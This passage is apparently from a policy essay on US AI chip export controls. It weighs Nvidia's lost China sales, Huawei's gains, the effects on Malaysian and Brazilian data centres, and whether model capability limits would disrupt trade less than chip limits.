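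Nvidia hardly needed the revenue it lost in China. Its revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was $115.8 billion, up 103 per cent on a year earlier, and it forecast about $130 billion for the next quarter without assuming any data-centre computing sales to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). If China still provided 13 per cent of revenue, that would be worth about $15 billion a quarter, but the actual loss is smaller because Nvidia can't make enough chips to meet demand and can sell to other customers the chips it can't sell to China.

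The longer-term loss could be larger. Programmers write AI software for Nvidia's chips partly because most others do. If Chinese developers spend several years writing for Huawei's chips instead, Nvidia may not win them back when the rules change.

### The H200 and Beijing's refusal

The H200 is a much better chip than the H20. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to China if the US government received a 25 per cent cut, and BIS opened the licence process in January. The think tank IFP (2026) estimated that the rule could allow exports of up to one million chips, nearly all of them H200s. That would be about four times the computing power China could manufacture in 2026.

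Few of these chips seem to have reached Chinese data centres. In November 2026, an estimated 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Chinese import approval, equivalent to more than two years of Chinese production at that rate. Nvidia left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecasts in both August and November, which suggests that it did not expect steady orders, although forecasts do not record actual sales.

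Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, explain that Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying the H200 because it wanted to steer demand towards Chinese chips. This policy is compatible with an all-out race for the most capable AI, because a government may accept weaker models for a few years to avoid depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off. Graylin and Rosenwasser instead take it as a sign that China is not in such a race, arguing that a country in one would not refuse the better chip. Chinese companies kept renting the best Nvidia chips abroad, which suggests the laboratories wanted them even if their government did not.

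### How much of Huawei's growth the controls caused

Chinese chip makers have gained much of the business that Nvidia lost. TrendForce, a market research firm, forecast in 2025 that foreign chips would fall from 63 per cent of China's AI server market to 42 per cent in one year, while Chinese suppliers such as Huawei would reach 40 per cent. Cambricon, a smaller designer, had revenue of 2.9 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, more than forty times its tiny revenue a year earlier. However, market share is a poor measure of computing power. BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year.

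Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat* quotes an analyst who blamed US restrictions for "fueling domestic chipmaking in China". The timing supports this. While Chinese internet companies could buy Nvidia's best chips, they bought few others. Jensen Huang has said Nvidia once had 95 per cent of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips. A Chinese cloud firm that might have ignored Huawei in 2021 had to take it seriously after Washington stopped H20 sales.

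China's push to build its own chip industry is older than the chip limits. Beijing set up a national semiconductor fund in 2014 and has added to it twice. Huawei launched its Ascend 910 AI chip in 2019, three years before the first limits. Perhaps the best evidence is that in late 2023 China issued guidelines to move government computers away from ordinary Intel and AMD processors, which American companies could still sell freely. Fear of future controls may also have contributed, but officials plainly wanted domestic suppliers even where they could buy American ones.

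Export controls on chips bring Huawei customers, but controls on chip-making machines and high-bandwidth memory hold Chinese chip makers back and limit how many chips Huawei can deliver. Critics who count only the extra customers overstate how much the controls have helped Huawei.

It is reasonable to credit industrial policy with creating China's chip suppliers and the export controls with bringing them customers sooner, though nobody has a good estimate of how much sooner. Since autumn 2025, Beijing has itself steered customers to them by keeping buyers away from chips that Washington had approved. It might not have done so without three years of changing American rules, so the controls could still be an indirect cause of this shift.

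### The objections to ranking countries

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the first to place worldwide limits on cloud firms and their host countries. It sorted countries into three groups, and only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in the favoured one. On the day BIS announced the rule, two European commissioners objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. A company in Warsaw would have faced a cap on chips that a competitor in Berlin would not, even though both are in the EU's single market.

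American firms also objected. Microsoft warned that countries in the middle group, such as Poland, India and Singapore, would turn to Chinese suppliers if they could not count on American ones. SemiAnalysis doubted that Western demand would make up for sales lost elsewhere, citing falling H100 prices. Demand turned out to be much stronger than it expected, but BIS never enforced the caps, so their cost is unknown.

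Buyers still faced uncertainty after the rule was dropped. In late February 2026 the Commerce Department sent other agencies the draft that would have tied large foreign purchases to investment in the United States, then withdrew it without explanation, according to Tom's Hardware. A company planning a data centre in Jakarta therefore could not be sure which rules would apply to its chips from May 2025 until November 2026, when BIS began to require licences there.

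### Malaysia and its neighbours after November 2026

Malaysia had the most to lose from the November rule on rented chips. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Teoh (2026) reports in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that industry insiders estimate about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. That estimate is consistent with Nvidia's 49 per cent limit on its cloud partners' Chinese business.

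Bankers told Teoh that lenders had paused about half of all financing deals for new Malaysian data centres and expected delays of up to six months. Her article appeared on 13 November, before BIS issued the rule. Lenders were reacting partly to the controls they expected and partly to the Megaspeed affair, which had led Huang to resign as Nvidia's chief executive (the board reinstated him on 23 November). YTL Power, whose data-centre arm is an Nvidia partner, lost an eighth of its market value (RM5.5 billion) that week as investors tried to work out its exposure to Megaspeed.

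Investment may have been slowing well before the rule. Malaysia approved RM95.8 billion of data-centre projects in the first half of 2026, and *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) gives a nine-month total of RM123.5 billion. If both figures use the same definition, approvals fell from about RM48 billion a quarter in the first half to about RM28 billion in the third quarter.

The rule's clearest direct effect is on deliveries. Dell and Supermicro told customers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not let them ship servers already on order, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. The rule requires a licence but does not ban sales, so Nvidia has gone further than it requires, at least while the company works out how to comply.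 The halt covers whole countries, so it blocks orders from local buyers such as Thai banks as well as those from Chinese tenants.

In Johor, Malaysia's main data-centre region, a property consultant told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not left. A former manager of a Malaysian project said that up to half of the future capacity operators have signed for in South-east Asia "may not happen", though this is one unnamed person's guess. He added that operators, to lock in prices, may have reserved far more electricity than they needed, half of it for Chinese clients. Some of the capacity that disappears may therefore have existed only on paper. Malaysia's 117 approved sites could draw up to 23,500 megawatts, nearly seventeen times the capacity behind Teoh's estimate, so most of the risk is to unfinished data centres.

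SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or operators have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to a summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The article it summarises, by Nanos and colleagues, also mentions at least $11 billion of value in 2026 that appears in public trade statistics. Adding the two figures would be a mistake, because the servers in the trade statistics may be the ones that the cloud contracts would have used. Some of the delayed business in the $12.58 billion could also return if BIS grants licences. Moonshot's abandoned Indonesian deal, at $150 million, would be about 1 per cent of that total.

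Data-centre operators are more exposed than Nvidia because they can't move their buildings. An operator in Johor that loses a Chinese tenant has to find another customer who wants computing there. It might well find one at late-November rental prices, but it still has to repay its loans in the meantime.

### New work for Malaysian officials and an unexplained rule for Brazil

The rule has also created work for other governments. BIS now wants to know who data centres' end users are, but Malaysian law does not require data centres to reveal this. Malaysia's trade minister asked Washington for details of the licence requirements and promised to pass them on to all 117 projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported that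 his government is also considering a law to monitor data centres and the chips they use. After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related entities in late November, Malaysia told operators not to host or serve them.

This cooperation helps BIS, which has few officers abroad. But Singapore's authorities complained that they had "received limited information or assistance" from American officials during their own 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies.

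Brazil's place on the list is harder to understand. In *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026), The Brazilian Report writes that BIS never explained it and that the most likely reason is a project at the port of Pecém. Souza, in *Data center no Brasil*, points to a data centre in the same state that belongs to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. If that is the reason, a rule for the whole country is a clumsy response. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, notes that the rule may affect a supercomputer that the Brazilian government plans to buy, as well as private data centres that a Brazilian incentive programme was meant to attract.

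The exemption for buyers with a US parent also favours American companies in foreign markets. An American cloud company can equip a data centre in São Paulo while its supplier only has to file reports, but a Brazilian competitor has to wait for a licence. Security could justify some of that difference, since American officials can more easily investigate an American parent, but a Brazilian firm will still see it as protection for its rivals.

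### What customers did after the Anthropic order

The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave foreign customers a different reason to worry, because they lost a service many were already using. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the order damaged trust in American AI and that customers will look for alternatives. They list three launches from the following days. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders. The city of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. In Japan, Sakana promoted its model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

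These examples show that sellers saw an opportunity, but not that customers left. No company can train a model like GLM-5.2 overnight, so Z.AI can only have changed when it released the model or how it marketed it. Graylin and Rosenwasser also mention that Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think build on Qwen, but both projects chose it in 2025.

The essay cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models through one account. Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of use among its top models in 2026. The essay appeared less than three weeks after the order, so most of the increase probably came before the order, when low prices and better Chinese models were already reason enough to switch.

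OpenRouter also covers only part of the market. It excludes people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, companies that buy from a model's developer or a large cloud provider, and anyone who runs an open-weight model privately. Its customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they are probably more sensitive to price than most. OpenRouter measures usage in tokens rather than spending. If every Chinese token cost the same as DeepSeek V4-Pro's did in the British hacking tests, and every other token cost the same as one from Anthropic's Opus models, Chinese models with 61 per cent of the tokens would receive about 2 per cent of the spending. Real prices vary much more than in this example, but 61 per cent of tokens could easily mean a small share of revenue.

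The shift may still matter, because a developer who builds a product around an open-weight model can run it without anyone's permission and may stay with it when a better American model appears. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, even the American defence contractor Palantir has advised customers to use open-weight models to "control their fate". The June order strengthened that argument for every foreign customer, including those that did not use Fable 5.

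### Whether a capability limit would keep markets more open

Supporters of capability limits say that such rules would not affect ordinary trade, which is correct for most of the buyers above. A limit on models' hacking ability would not have delayed Brazil's supercomputer or the Thai bank's servers, and a Malaysian data centre could have kept its Chinese tenants. The limit would have applied to a handful of models from a few companies, while the November rule requires licences for nearly every advanced chip bound for five countries.

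Those few models, though, are among the most valuable products that American AI companies sell, and licensing delays are a bigger problem for them than the expense of testing. A hundred runs of the British network attack with an Opus model cost under $10,000. But in mid-2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking ability by as little as four months. A developer that waited 90 days for a licence would have lost three-quarters of that lead before its first foreign sale. An H200, by contrast, is still worth buying more than two years after Nvidia launched it.

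A hosted model can also disappear after the customer has come to depend on it. The loss of a chip licence stops the next delivery, but the chips in the building usually keep working. Fable 5 was gone for eighteen days. A careful customer would keep a second supplier ready if:

p × L > c

Here p is the chance of a withdrawal in a given year, L is what the customer would lose, and c is the yearly cost of the second supplier. A firm that would lose $2 million and puts the chance at one in ten should be willing to pay up to $200,000 a year for a backup. Before June 2026, most customers would have put p close to zero for an American model. The order raised p even for models well below any plausible ceiling, because the US government had not published a ceiling.

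A published ceiling with an agreed test before release would bring p back down, so the June order is a poor guide to how a well-designed rule would affect trade. Developers would still face some uncertainty near the limit, where a new safeguard failure or better tools could change the test result. Chip rules have also been unpredictable. Nvidia learned about the H20 restriction by letter, and buyers in South-east Asia learned in November that servers they had already ordered would not arrive.

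A capability limit probably keeps far more trade open than a chip limit, provided that officials publish it and give customers notice before withdrawing anything. Without those conditions, it can frighten customers it was never meant to target. A capability limit also allows the rentals that the November rule is meant to stop.

### When lost sales are worth it

Export controls always mean giving up some sales, and a government can reasonably decide that the security is worth the cost. For the H20, the cost was fairly low. Nvidia's own estimate of $2 billion to $5 billion in revenue a quarter comes to $8 billion to $20 billion a year, or roughly 1 to 2 per cent of US defence spending. The true loss is smaller, because only part of that revenue would have been profit and Nvidia could use some of the same factory capacity for other customers. If the controls delay a rival's military use of AI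 by even a few months, many defence planners would consider the delay well worth the lost sales.

The common argument that lost sales leave American companies with less money for research is not convincing for Nvidia, which spent $7.1 billion on research and development in the quarter to July 2026 and returned about $26 billion to its shareholders. The argument is better for the makers of chip-making machines. Applied Materials got 37 per cent of its revenue from China in fiscal 2024 and does not have as many other customers waiting to buy as Nvidia does.

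A stronger objection is that Malaysian lenders and Brazilian cloud firms bear much of the cost of the November rule without a say in it, while American voters get whatever security it provides. Their governments can respond by buying from China, which would reduce American sales and, over time, American influence over where chips go. Huawei can't yet supply many of these countries because it struggles to meet demand in China. Quick approval for projects with no Chinese tenants would lower the cost to these countries without giving Chinese developers any more computing power.
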